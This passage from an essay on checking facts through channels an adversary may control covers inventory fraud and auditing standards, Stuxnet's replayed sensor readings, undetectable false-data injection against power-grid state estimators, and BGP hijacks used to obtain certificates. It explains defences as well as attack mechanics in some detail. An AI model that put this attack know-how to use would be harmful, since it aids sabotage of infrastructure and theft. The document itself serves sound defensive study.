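which has the same form as the expression for several channels under common control. With $s=0.2$ and a tenth of the items false, 29 clean items have a likelihood ratio of about 4, instead of the 21 they would have in an honest sample. No number of further items can raise it above 5.

Steering inspectors works only if the deceiver has some real goods to show them. The containers opened in Rotterdam came from a list that Trafigura had agreed with the seller, but they still exposed the fraud, perhaps because there was so little nickel to steer the inspectors towards. De Angelis had some oil and could move it between tanks. If inspectors had measured ten tanks a day and he had pumped the same oil into the next ten overnight, he could have passed inspection on all 139 with only ten tanks of oil.

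An inspector should therefore choose both the items and the time of the visit, and keep both secret until she arrives. The surprise visit of 1960 found water in every tank it reached, but it stopped being useful when the inspectors went home for the weekend. If the goods can be moved, she needs enough colleagues to count every site at once, or seals on the valves and doors of the sites already counted. She should bring her own instrument and test it on something known, because the client's scale is part of a channel the client controls. She should also measure a property that is expensive to imitate, unlike a label, which costs almost nothing to fake. A handheld X-ray analyser can identify the elements at the surface of a metal within seconds, but a forger might plate steel with nickel, so she should also cut or drill a few pieces.

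American auditing rules already contain much of this advice. The PCAOB's standard on fraud, AS 2401, suggests that auditors who see a risk of false stock attend counts unannounced or have all locations counted on the same date. It also suggests looking inside boxes, checking whether goods are stacked around a hollow space, and testing the purity of liquids. These suggestions apply only if the auditor first suspects such a risk.

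### When software runs the inspection

A company may let software book an inspector's visits, draw the sample and store the results. An adversary who controls the booking can have real goods in place on the day of the visit. If he controls the draw, he can leave out the false items, and the sample will look as random as any other. If he controls the stored results, he can change the entry after the inspector finds stones in place of the goods.

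Controlling any one of the three programs may be enough for the adversary, so buying them from three suppliers does not protect the company. If each program has an independent 1% chance of being under his control, the chance that he controls at least one is almost 3%. The steps of a single inspection are parts of one channel rather than separate channels, so each step gives him another place to interfere.

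The inspector can take back control of selecting the items and recording the results. She first gets a complete list of the items and their locations and keeps a copy that nobody can alter. She draws random numbers only after that, using dice or a source such as a public lottery, and matches them to the list by a rule fixed in advance. Anyone can later repeat the calculation and confirm that she visited the right items. Because the list may omit items, she should also pick some from the shelves and look for them in the records. She writes down each reading on the spot, and someone outside the company compares her notes with the stored results.

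During the 2020 pandemic, many auditors watched inventory counts over live video while a client's employee carried the camera through the warehouse. The employee could show the same shelf twice or avoid a corner, and after the Arup call an auditor cannot assume that live video is real. She can ask him to open a box she picks on the spot and weigh the contents, which defeats a recording made in advance, but she still has to trust that his scale is accurate and that he is in the right building.

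A drone can photograph thousands of pallets in a night and read their barcodes, so it is practical to check every item instead of a sample. But barcodes and photographs don't verify what is inside a package. Photographs of the bags in Rotterdam would have confirmed only that the bags were there. A sensible auditor would use the drone to count everything, then visit in person to open a random sample. She would also have her own firm fly the drone if possible.

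The PCAOB's AS 2510 still treats the auditor's presence as ordinarily necessary when a company determines its stock by a physical count. The international standard, ISA 501, requires auditors to attend the count if the stock is material, unless attendance is impracticable, and general inconvenience does not qualify. Neither standard gives detailed rules for drones, so auditors have to apply the general rules about evidence. A count file from the client's own drone is information produced by the company, so under the PCAOB's AS 1105 an auditor who uses it must test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them.

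### Costs and limits

Saini said that removing a container from a port, inspecting it, resealing it and returning it could take one or two weeks. When Trafigura began opening hundreds of containers in Rotterdam, Jebel Ali and Kaohsiung in January 2023, it had to arrange customs officers, surveyors and warehouses, and its lawyers had to consider whether the carriers would alert the shippers. Inspections also strain business relationships. Trafigura had a contractual right to open the containers without asking, but Gupta had repeatedly warned it not to disrupt his sales, and it tried to be accommodating. The cost of inspecting a few containers a year would have been trivial compared with a possible loss of $500 million. A buyer of low-value goods from many honest suppliers might reasonably decide that inspections aren't worth the cost.

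Physical inspection cannot establish debts or ownership. An inspector at McKesson would have discovered that the drugs were missing, but she could not have seen whether customers owed the company money. In two of the disputed trades, Trafigura alleged that the containers did hold nickel but that the seller had caused two sets of bills of lading to be issued for the same metal, one to Trafigura and one to another company. Opening the containers would have confirmed that the nickel was there but left Trafigura just as exposed to the other company's claim. To check ownership, an inspector needs to ask the carrier and the lenders, who may hold a competing claim.

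An inspection also cannot establish what somebody intends to do. In Iraq, UN inspectors could show that the wall at Djerf al-Naddaf was permanent, but they could not have learned from measuring it what the government planned for the following year.

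## False sensor readings that agree, in Stuxnet and in power grids

The staff of a power grid or a chemical plant need to know its pressures, speeds and flows from one second to the next, so they depend on sensors. The readings usually reach them through an industrial controller, a small computer that also operates valves and motors. An adversary who takes over the controller can change what the machinery does while still sending the staff normal readings.

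The makers of Stuxnet, malicious software that a Belarusian anti-virus company found in 2010, designed it to produce false sensor readings that agreed with each other at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that break if the gas pressure or the speed is wrong. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), a detailed technical account by Ralph Langner, a specialist in control system security, describes an early version of Stuxnet that raised the pressure and a later one that changed the speed.

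### What the operators at Natanz could see

Somebody submitted the early version of Stuxnet to a public virus-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody recognised it for years. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues analysed it for the security company Symantec in *Stuxnet 0.5* and found that the program waited until the plant was running steadily, then recorded the controller's inputs 21 times, one second apart. During the attack it played these 21 seconds back in a loop, so the operators would have seen real but old readings from their own plant.

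The alarm software and the controller's legitimate program both received the same replayed loop. The alarm software was therefore like an AI agent that reads a corrupted software detector, while the legitimate program kept running and sending commands that no longer had any effect. Suppose the screens show normal values 98% of the time when all is well, and always during a replay. A normal screen then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 for all being well over a replay, so seeing one very slightly lowers the odds that all is well.

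These controllers ran the plant's protection system, which Iran needed because its centrifuges broke so often. The system cut off any centrifuge that vibrated and released gas when the pressure rose. Each group of centrifuges also had its own pressure controller, but the main controller had a data link to these devices. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet used this link to change their calibration so that they treated any pressure as normal. The cut set was therefore the main controller alone, although an engineer looking at a diagram of the plant could have counted the screens, the alarms, the protection program and the pressure controllers as four safeguards.

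The later version, which appeared in 2009, attacked different controllers. It ran the centrifuges about a third too fast for 15 minutes and, about a month later, slowed them down and sped them up again. Analysts disagree about how it hid this. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* reports that Stuxnet recorded normal speeds and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner calls playback in this version a common misconception. By his account, Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program, so nothing updated the speeds in its memory, and any screen that read them would have kept showing the last normal values. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since Langner describes the controller and the dossier describes the Windows computer that reads from it. Either way, the operators would have seen the steady, normal speed they expected, since these centrifuges hardly ever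 change speed.

An engineer who suspected the controller might have checked its program. But if he read it with an infected computer, the computer showed him a clean copy, according to the dossier. Stuxnet also controlled the path this check used, even though the check seemed to bypass the screens and inspect the controller directly.

Other signs of the attack were outside Stuxnet's control. Langner points out that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 or more centrifuges slow down and speed up together if they had taken off their protective headsets. If the pitch of the hum follows the rotation speed, spinning a third faster than normal would raise it by about a musical fourth, which most people would notice. An infected monitoring computer also queried the controllers every five seconds for data that had no legitimate use. Langner's laboratory saw these queries in its recordings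 of network traffic, and he thinks engineers at Natanz would have needed only hours to spot them once they looked.

The later version also left the protection system running. When centrifuges broke, that system would have cut them off, and the operators would have seen them go out of service. Centrifuges weakened by the pressure attack might also have broken days later, when the screens were showing live values again. So the operators probably saw the damage, but they had no reason to suspect sabotage because broken centrifuges were normal at Natanz. Press photographs of a presidential visit in 2008 show a screen with two centrifuges marked as out of service, which nobody had seen a need to hide.

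Langner (2011) noted that Symantec had confirmed his finding about the recorded inputs. Langner and Symantec had each analyzed the code themselves, so their agreement is good evidence of what the code would do. It is much weaker evidence of what happened at Natanz, because they were studying the same program and nobody outside Iran knew how many controllers it had infected.

### What the inspectors' counts could show

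Nuclear inspectors from the IAEA provided evidence that did not pass through any controller. They visited Natanz and reported every three months how many centrifuges were installed and how many were enriching uranium. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) compared these reports in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, written for the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington.

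The number of installed centrifuges peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. Most of the trouble was in one module, which had 18 cascades (linked groups of 164 centrifuges). Twelve of the 18 were enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. In February 2010 the IAEA reported that Iran had disconnected 11 cascades, containing 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and his co-authors concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010.

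Officials close to the IAEA put the normal centrifuge failure rate at up to 10% a year. For the whole plant, that is at most about 220 centrifuges in three months. If Iran lost 1,000 in that time, the failure rate was more than four times the normal maximum.

The counts did not show the cause, since a batch of badly made parts might also have broken a thousand centrifuges. Albright and colleagues thought it odd that the second module would be worse built than the first, and that badly made centrifuges would take so long to fail, but they did not rule out this explanation. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the motor-control equipment that Stuxnet looked for, because Iran had never let the inspectors examine its controls closely. Langner also accepts that the 2009 problems could have had a completely different cause.

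Other outside measurements pointed in different directions. The plant produced enriched uranium faster between November 2009 and February 2010 than before, which could mean that the damage was slight or that Iran had quickly replaced what broke. In *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, Albright, Stricker and Walrond (November 2010) pointed out an unexplained halt in enrichment and asked whether Stuxnet had caused it. A year later ISIS (2011) examined how much enriched uranium the plant obtained from each unit of raw material. This ratio rose after the suspected attack and by the autumn of 2011 was back near its level of summer 2009. By then ISIS was stating as fact that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, although neither the ratio nor the count could distinguish damage by Stuxnet from failures caused by faulty parts.

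In November 2010 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". His statement deserves some weight because he had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassment, though the head of Iran's nuclear agency had said days earlier that vigilant staff had prevented any harm. Ahmadinejad's admission and the inspectors' counts came from separate sources, and both support the conclusion that there was damage. They do not establish how much, since Ahmadinejad had a reason to play it down and the inspectors could only count machines.

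### The same wrong answer on every computer

An engineer who distrusts a result may repeat the calculation on another machine. In 2026 researchers at the security company SentinelOne described fast16, malicious software from 2005 that was apparently designed to defeat this check. It altered the results of high-precision calculation programs and could copy itself to other computers. The researchers believe its makers wanted "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

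Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet* reports that the targets included programs for simulating crashes, buildings and the movement of water. The errors were small and systematic. A second run on another machine would expose a random fault in the first by giving a different answer. But if fast16 is on both machines, the second run gives the same wrong answer, and the engineer becomes more confident in it. The engineer would learn more by sending the problem to a laboratory that had never exchanged files with their own, or by building the part and testing it. The researchers inferred the malware's purpose from its code, and nobody has shown that a particular project failed because of it.

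### How a power grid checks its meters

Grid operators have a more formal check than comparing two screens. They have more meters than they strictly need, and software compares all the readings with the laws that govern how power flows. The usual simplified model is

$$z = Hx + e.$$

Here $z$ is the list of $m$ meter readings, and $x$ is the list of $n$ unknown quantities that describe the grid, mainly the timing of the alternating voltage at each substation relative to the others. The matrix $H$ represents the grid's wiring and gives the reading each meter should show for any $x$, and $e$ is ordinary measurement error. A program called a state estimator finds the $\hat{x}$ that best fits the readings, usually by least squares. It then computes the residual, $z - H\hat{x}$, which is the difference between the actual readings and those predicted by the best fit, and raises an alarm if the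 residual is large.

This works well for a broken meter, because its reading will clash with the others. But Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that some false readings never clash. Suppose an attacker picks any false change $c$ in the state of the grid and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The estimator then finds $\hat{x} + c$ instead of $\hat{x}$, and the new residual is

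$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The residual is exactly the same as before the attack. The attacker has changed the readings to those that accurate meters would show if the grid were in another possible state. The test measures whether the readings are consistent with one another, and the altered set is as consistent as the original.

The smallest example has three meters on one power line, so $n = 1$ and every entry of $H$ is 1. The least-squares estimate is the average of the three readings. The line actually carries 100 megawatts (MW).

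| Situation | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimate | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 101 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Attacker adds 30 to all three | 131 | 129 | 130 | 130 | 2 |
| Attacker cannot alter meter 3 | 131 | 129 | 100 | 120 | 602 |

In the second row, the operator believes the line is carrying 30% more than it is, and may cut off customers to relieve it. The meters still disagree slightly, so their readings do not look suspiciously tidy. In the third row, the meters again disagree enough to set off the alarm.

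However, the alarm does not show which readings are false. Software commonly handles bad data by removing the reading that fits worst and estimating again. In the third row, that is the correct reading, because its residual is −20 and the other residuals are 11 and 9. Once it is removed, the other two meters agree on 130 and the alarm stops. The German officers who trusted their agents over their own direction-finding equipment made the same mistake. To benefit from a protected meter, the operator has to mark it as protected in the software, so that a conflict counts as evidence against the other two.

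Protecting one meter still leaves room for small false readings. Suppose each meter has a typical error of 1 MW and the operator sets the alarm so that genuine readings trigger it one time in a hundred. The alarm then goes off when the sum of squares exceeds about 9.2. An attacker who shifts the two unprotected meters by 2 MW adds only about 2.7 to the sum on average, and will usually escape notice. But he can no longer move the estimate by 30 MW, which is what the operator mostly cares about.

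### Which meters to protect

On a real grid, the attacker rarely needs to control every meter. Liu and colleagues proved that control of any $m - n + 1$ meters is enough to create a false state that passes the test, because the remaining $n - 1$ uncompromised meters cannot determine $n$ unknowns. Depending on which meters the attacker controls, far fewer may be enough.

Bobba and colleagues (2010) showed in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that an operator can detect every attack of the form $Hc$ if and only if it protects a set of basic measurements. Such a set contains the fewest readings from which one could work out the whole state of the grid. Any false state would change at least one of these readings, and the attacker cannot alter them if they are protected. If the protected readings do not determine the state, some false state leaves them all unchanged,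 and an attacker who controls the other meters can use it.

The basic set always contains $n$ meters, but not every choice of $n$ meters works. For example, suppose a substation feeds two lines, A and B, with negligible losses. Meters A1 and A2 both measure line A, meter B measures line B, and meter T measures the total. The two unknowns are the flows on the lines.

| Meters the attacker cannot alter | Large falsehood that still passes |
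|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | B and T both read 30 MW too high |
| T only | A1 and A2 read 30 MW too high, B reads 30 MW too low |
| A1 and B | None |
| A1 and T | None |
| B and T | None |

An operator who secures A1 and A2 has two protected channels that agree perfectly, but both report the same fact, so the other fact is still unprotected. For the same money, she could have secured A1 and T and prevented every large falsehood.

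The more spare meters a grid has, the smaller the share that operators need to protect. A test network that researchers often use has 118 nodes and 186 lines. If operators meter every node and both ends of every line, they have 490 readings but only 117 unknowns, so they need to protect fewer than a quarter of the meters. Bobba and colleagues also considered verifying some of the unknowns directly, which reduces the number of meters that need protection. Phasor measurement units can do this by timing the voltage against a satellite clock, but they depend on the satellite signal. An attacker who transmits a false signal could shift their clocks, and at 60 hertz a timing error of one millisecond looks like a change of about 22 degrees in the voltage angle.

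Protecting only the minimum number of meters also leaves no margin for failure. If the attacker controls all the unprotected meters and gains one of the 117 protected ones, the remaining 116 no longer determine the state. If each protected meter has an independent 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least one is 69%. At 0.1% per meter, it is 11%. A careful operator would therefore protect some spares too, and would avoid giving all the protected meters the same password or maintenance firm.

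Encrypting and signing a meter's messages is not enough to make the meter a protected channel. A signature can show that a number came from the meter and that nobody changed it on the way, but if an attacker has recalibrated the meter, it will sign a false number. Langner thinks Stuxnet recalibrated the pressure controllers in this way.

### What the result assumes

The proof uses a linear model, the DC approximation, which ignores losses and assumes that voltage angles differ little between substations. Many operators use the full nonlinear equations, under which an injected error of the form $Hc$ leaves some trace in the residual, and a larger error leaves more. Hug and Giampapa (2012) found that hidden attacks remain possible in the nonlinear case, though the attacker needs to know more about the current state of the grid. They also pointed out that junctions with no generator or customer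 help the defender. The power flowing into such a junction must equal the power flowing out, so the estimator can treat this as a perfect measurement that no attacker can alter.

The attacker also has to know $H$. Grid companies keep their network data confidential, but Kim, Tong and Thomas (2015) showed that an attacker who records enough readings can estimate what he needs from how they vary together, without a map of the grid. Morrow and colleagues (2012) proposed that operators make small changes to the electrical properties of some lines. The true $H$ then differs from the one the attacker has learned, so his false readings no longer fit. The operator has to keep the changes secret and make them large enough to stand out from measurement error without making the grid much less efficient.

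Operators can be wrong about $H$ too. $H$ depends on which switches are open, and reports about the switches travel over the same kind of network as the meter readings. An attacker who can falsify both could show operators a false grid layout and meter readings consistent with it.

Liu and colleagues tested their attacks in simulations of standard networks, not on a working grid. A real attacker would have to alter the readings of the right meters at the same time and keep adjusting them as demand changed. This would be very difficult in practice for a human intruder with access to a few substations, but much easier for anybody who controls the computer that collects all the readings.

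### Sensors outside the control system

The grid result also suggests that Natanz lacked a check on centrifuge speed that Stuxnet could not falsify. The plant had far more instruments than comparable European plants, but nearly all of them reported to controllers that Stuxnet could take over. A microphone in the centrifuge hall, with its own recorder and no connection to the plant's network, would have had a good chance of revealing the changes in speed.

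It might not have revealed the earlier attack, because gas pressure can rise without much noise. To detect that attack, the staff would have needed a mechanical gauge on the pipe and somebody to read it. This is the same problem as protecting meters A1 and A2 but neither B nor T. An independent sensor can check only what it measures, so a plant has to identify the ways its machinery can break and find an independent measurement for each.

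False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a microphone checks the sound of one cascade every minute and wrongly reports a change one time in a thousand. It will raise about 43 false alarms a month, and a module of 18 cascades will raise nearly 800. Staff would soon ignore them. An attack that lasts 15 minutes should produce a run of alarms, so the plant could respond only after five in a row. If the errors were independent, five in a row would almost never happen by chance. But noise from a pump or a truck parked outside can also last five minutes, so the engineers would have to measure how often that happens before relying on the rule.

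Operators can also check the readings they already receive for signs of a replay. Suppose the last digit of one gauge takes one of ten values at random each second. The chance that 21 seconds of readings repeat the previous 21 is then one in $10^{21}$, so a simple program that checked for repeats could have caught Stuxnet's loop. This check would have failed if the gauge rounded its readings so coarsely that they hardly varied, and an adaptive adversary could defeat it by adding a little noise to the recording.

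Mo and Sinopoli (2009) proposed a better test, in which the operator adds small random changes to the commands and checks whether the readings respond. Readings recorded earlier won't show that response. The drawback is that the changes keep the machinery slightly off its best setting. At Natanz, though, the malicious code sat between the controller's program and the machinery, so it would have received each random command and could in principle have calculated readings to match. An operator could avoid this by turning a valve by hand at a time she chose and asking a colleague whether the number on the screen had changed.

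The people who install an independent sensor need to be chosen as carefully as the sensor. Langner thinks Stuxnet reached Natanz on the laptops and memory sticks of contractors, who had permission to connect them to the plant's most important equipment. If one of those contractors had installed the microphone and set it up from the same laptop, the attacker would have controlled that separate sensor too.

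## Checking website ownership from several places on the internet

A plant can install a microphone that isn't connected to the attacker's laptop, but the organisations that check who controls a website have to use the public internet, where an attacker with access to one network can redirect other people's traffic. Since 2025 they have had to repeat the check from several distant places and compare the results. Researchers have tested this defence by actually announcing false routes, which let them measure how independent the channels were.

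### What a certificate is

When a customer visits her bank's website, her browser needs evidence that it has reached the bank's server. The server sends a certificate, a file that ties the site's domain name (such as example.com) to a cryptographic key. An organisation called a certificate authority, or issuer, signs the certificate. The browser uses the key to set up an encrypted connection. Browsers accept certificates from several hundred issuers.

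Before signing a certificate, the issuer must check that the applicant controls the domain. In one common method, it gives the applicant a random code to put in a file on the website. The issuer then looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, and fetches the file. If the code is there, it signs the certificate. The issuer often fetches the file over an unencrypted connection, because the site may not yet have the certificate required for encryption.

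### How a false route deceives the issuer

The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach, and their neighbours pass the announcements on. The announcements are not signed, so a network can announce a block that belongs to somebody else. Part or all of the internet then sends that block's traffic to the wrong place. Engineers call this a hijack.

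An attacker who can falsify the route to a website applies for a certificate in the victim's name and puts the issuer's verification code on his own server. The issuer's request follows the false route to that server, where the issuer finds the code and signs the certificate. The attacker then has a valid certificate for a site he doesn't own. Visitors whose traffic follows the same false route get an encrypted connection to him and see no warning. The page and the certificate both depend on the route he controls, so they only appear to support each other.

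Thieves used this method twice in 2022. On 3 February they stole about $2 million from users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, according to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. The Internet Society's *KlaySwap* explains that they targeted the servers of KakaoTalk, a messaging service whose software KLAYswap used, rather than KLAYswap's own, and sent users a malicious version of that software. Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues report in *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web's security to steal $2 million* that the issuer ZeroSSL gave the thieves a certificate for developers.kakao.com.

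In August other thieves attacked Celer Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. Coinbase's *Celer Bridge incident analysis* describes how they took over the address that told users' software where to send money. APNIC's *What can be learned from BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* (2022) puts the loss at about $235,000. Celer had obtained its own certificates from Amazon and Let's Encrypt, a large free issuer, but the thieves went to GoGetSSL, a provider in Latvia, for theirs. Using a careful issuer gives a site little protection if attackers can apply to a careless one, so every issuer has to use the better check.

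### The same check from several places

The CA/Browser Forum, an association of issuers and browser makers, writes the rules that issuers follow. Its *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) cited both thefts and proposed a defence called multi-perspective issuance corroboration. All 22 issuers that voted supported it.

The issuer first checks from its primary location, then repeats the check from remote locations. Each check has to find the same code. If the attacker announces exactly the same block of addresses as the victim, networks tend to follow the route to whichever of the two is closer. A remote check that reaches the real site finds no code there, which reveals the attack.

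CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* introduce the rule in stages.

| From | Minimum remote locations | How many must agree with the primary |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | No binding number, as issuers could sign anyway |
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | 3 |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | 4 |

An issuer that uses two to five remote locations may allow one to disagree, and an issuer that uses six or more may allow two. Since March 2026, the locations that agree must also lie in at least two of the five regions served by the internet's address registries. A September draft from the CA/Browser Forum (2026) keeps the same timetable and thresholds.

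All the locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart, as must the DNS servers they use to look up addresses. The locations may not share a stored DNS answer, because an attacker who corrupted it could deceive every location that read it, much as one contractor's e-mail misled the water director three times.

A certificate can currently last up to 200 days, so a hijack lasting a few minutes may give an attacker one that works for months unless somebody has it revoked. He still needs to redirect visitors to use it, but he can choose when. The Forum will cut the maximum lifetime to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

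### What simulations and real hijacks found

Researchers measure this defence by its resilience. For a victim $v$, let $A$ be the number of possible attackers and $S$ the number who could obtain a false certificate for $v$. Then

$$R(v) = 1 - \frac{S}{A}.$$

The resilience reported for a set of locations is usually the median over all victims. A resilience of 90% means that nine out of ten attackers are in the wrong place to succeed against the median victim. Real attacks may succeed more often than this suggests, because an adaptive adversary can look for a network from which the attack works.

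In *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*, Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2023) simulated attacks from 1,000 randomly chosen networks on about 1.35 million domains, taken from certificates that Let's Encrypt had issued. The attacker could target either the website or any of the unprotected DNS servers used to look it up, which gave the attacker about five times as many blocks of addresses to hijack as the website alone. At the time, Let's Encrypt used three remote locations, all in Amazon's cloud, and allowed one to disagree. The researchers compared this arrangement with about 11,000 others.

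| Remote locations | Median resilience if one may disagree | If all must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt's original three | 88.6% | 96.5% |
| Two more in Amazon's cloud | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Two more, using other clouds | 97.5% | 99.3% |

The best pair of locations to add under the lenient rule was Tokyo and Singapore, both in Google's cloud. The gain from 88.6% to 97.5% means the share of attackers who could deceive the issuer about the median domain fell from 11.4% to 2.5%.

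Simulated routes are often wrong, however. *A Framework to Evaluate MPIC Security using Real-World BGP Announcements* (Birge-Lee, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which simulated routes differed from real ones 80% of the time. The researchers therefore launched nearly 1,500 real hijacks, using only address blocks that they owned and that carried no public services. They rented 32 sites around the world from a hosting company. In each test, one site played the victim and another the attacker, and both announced the same block. After five minutes, 106 locations in the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds tried to fetch a file, and the researchers recorded which site each request reached. From these records they could later work out how any combination of locations would have voted. The experiment cost about $730.

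A single location achieved a median resilience of at most 53%, so an attack on a typical victim had about an even chance of succeeding. The paper's main claim is that the best sets of locations prevented more than 87% of the attacks. This is the lowest median among the best sets for each cloud, and some sets did considerably better. The results below are for six remote locations, of which two may disagree.

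| Cloud | Median without a primary location | Median with a primary | Average with a primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 97% | 100% | 82% |
| Amazon | 87% | 97% | 85% |
| Google | 87% | 90% | 67% |

The primary location helps because it must always agree, whereas an attack can succeed even if two of the others don't. The averages show that some victims were much less protected than the medians suggest. Microsoft's median of 100% means that at least 17 of the 32 victims were safe from every attacker in the test. But its average was 82%, so the other victims had an average resilience of no more than about 63%.

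Birge-Lee and colleagues also tested two systems already in use. Let's Encrypt, which by then had a primary and four remote locations, had a median of 82%. Cloudflare's system, with eight locations that must all agree, reached 97%.

The 12-point gap between the simulated 99.3% and the measured 87% does not show that the simulations were too optimistic, because the two figures were produced under different conditions. The simulations drew attackers from the whole internet, while all the attackers and victims in the field test were customers of one hosting company. The simulations included attacks on DNS servers, which lower the result, and the field test left them out. The simulations also accounted for signed routing records, which raise the result, while the figures in the table above do not. The 99.3% comes from a set of locations that mixed clouds and required full agreement, and the 87%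 from sets within one cloud that allowed two locations to disagree. The field test is better evidence of how real networks choose routes, but the simulations cover more of the methods a real attacker might use.

### Locations that share a cloud's routes

Two data centres can be 5,000 kilometres apart and still send their traffic through the same neighbouring networks. Cimaszewski and colleagues counted the neighbours each pair of data centres shared. Within one cloud, the average overlap was 34% for Amazon, 54% for Google and 78% for Microsoft. Between different clouds it was 10% to 25%, which is probably why adding a second cloud helped so much in the simulations.

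The field test complicates this explanation. Microsoft's data centres had the greatest overlap in 2023, but the best sets of locations in its cloud were the hardest to deceive in 2025. Two locations with the same neighbours can still send a given request through different ones. Birge-Lee and colleagues think Google did worst because, by default, it keeps traffic on its own network for as long as possible, so requests from different cities may take similar routes once they leave it. Amazon generally hands traffic over sooner, to a wider variety of networks. An issuer therefore learns more by testing its locations with a harmless hijack than by counting their neighbours. Google's issuer adjusted its locations and voting rule after seeing the results.

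An issuer can satisfy the Forum's rules with five data centres from a single cloud company, provided they are far enough apart and in at least two registry regions.

Where to put the locations also depends on how many may disagree. Let's Encrypt's original three were in Ohio, Oregon and Frankfurt. Since one was allowed to disagree, an attacker who captured both American locations could ignore Frankfurt, the location most likely to receive a different route. In the simulations, adding Stockholm raised the median resilience from 88.6% to 93.2%, because an attacker then had to capture at least one of the two European locations.

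A made-up example shows why such clusters can help. Suppose an issuer has six remote locations, and an attacker has an independent 50% chance of capturing each region. Capturing a region means capturing every location in it. The table leaves out the primary location.

| Locations in each region | Attack succeeds if two may disagree | Attack succeeds if all must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 25% | 25% |
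| 2, 2, 2 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 37.5% | 3.1% |

If all six remote locations must agree, spreading them over as many regions as possible works best. If two may disagree, the attacker can ignore any region that holds only one or two, so two groups of three are safer. In the field test, 64% to 89% of the best sets with a primary location likewise had three remote locations in each of two regions and the primary in a third. An issuer that put one location on each continent for independence could therefore end up with a weaker check.

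### The cost of requiring everyone to agree

Requiring all locations to agree raised Let's Encrypt's simulated resilience from 88.6% to 96.5% without new data centres, but it also causes some honest applicants to fail. Often the owner has just changed the site's DNS records and some servers still give the old answer, so a location that gets that answer cannot find the code.

Suppose each of five remote locations fails in this way for one honest applicant in a hundred, and that the failures are independent. If all five must agree, the issuer refuses 4.9% of honest applicants. If one may disagree, it refuses about 0.1%. In practice, the gap would be narrower because some failures are shared, as when one slow DNS server affects several locations. Let's Encrypt issued about 1.08 million certificates a day in the period that Cimaszewski and colleagues studied, so every extra tenth of a percentage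 point would have meant roughly 1,000 more refusals a day. The paper doesn't report a measured refusal rate, and without one nobody can tell whether the extra security is worth the additional refusals.

A refused applicant can try again at once, so for most applicants a refusal only causes a delay. It is more serious for a site whose certificate is about to expire, because visitors will see a warning once it does. Such cases will become more common as certificate lifetimes shorten, and from 2029 a site will need a new certificate about eight times a year. The rules set no limit on retries, which helps honest applicants but also lets an attacker keep trying. However, an issuer cannot combine agreeing locations from different attempts.

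Cimaszewski and colleagues suggest two ways to make full agreement more practical. Issuers could encourage owners to wait until a DNS change has spread before they apply. They could also distinguish harmless failures, such as some errors in which a DNS server reports that the name does not exist, from the responses that an attack would produce. The second idea needs care because an adversary could adapt to it. If an issuer ignored every location that got no reply, an attacker could flood the real website with traffic until it stopped answering, and the issuer would then ignore the locations the attacker had failed to capture.

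### Routes that capture every location

All of these figures concern attackers who announce the same block of addresses as the victim. An attacker can often do better by announcing a smaller block inside it. When two routes cover an address, routers use the one for the smaller block, even if it leads farther away. The false route can therefore attract traffic from the whole internet. When it does, every location finds the attacker's code and approves the request, so adding more locations doesn't help because the attacker controls what all of them see.

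The Celer Bridge thieves did this. In *Yet another BGP hijacking towards AS16509*, a discussion on a network operators' mailing list, Miao (2022) noted that Amazon had at first announced only one large block of about 2.1 million addresses. The thieves announced 256 of them. If networks everywhere accepted that route, checks from five continents would have approved the false certificate too. The Forum cited the theft in support of a defence that probably would not have prevented it, although the Forum's stated aim in its ballot was to stop attackers who announce an equal block.

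Amazon ended the hijack after about three hours by announcing a smaller block itself. Networks usually reject blocks of fewer than 256 addresses, so an attacker cannot use a smaller block against an owner who already announces one of that size. Owners can also use a system called RPKI to publish a signed record of which network may announce their addresses and how small the blocks may be. Cimaszewski and colleagues found that 89.5% of the blocks an attacker might target either were already as small as 256 addresses or had a valid record. The records stop a false route only where networks check them. Even then, an attacker can forge a route that appears to end at the rightful network, and if the record allows small blocks, that route can capture traffic from every location. The Forum recommends, but does not require, that issuers check from networks that discard routes that violate the records.

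Even with perfect routing, all the locations check the same website. An intruder who has broken into its server can put the code there and pass the check from every location, because the check tests control of the site, not ownership.

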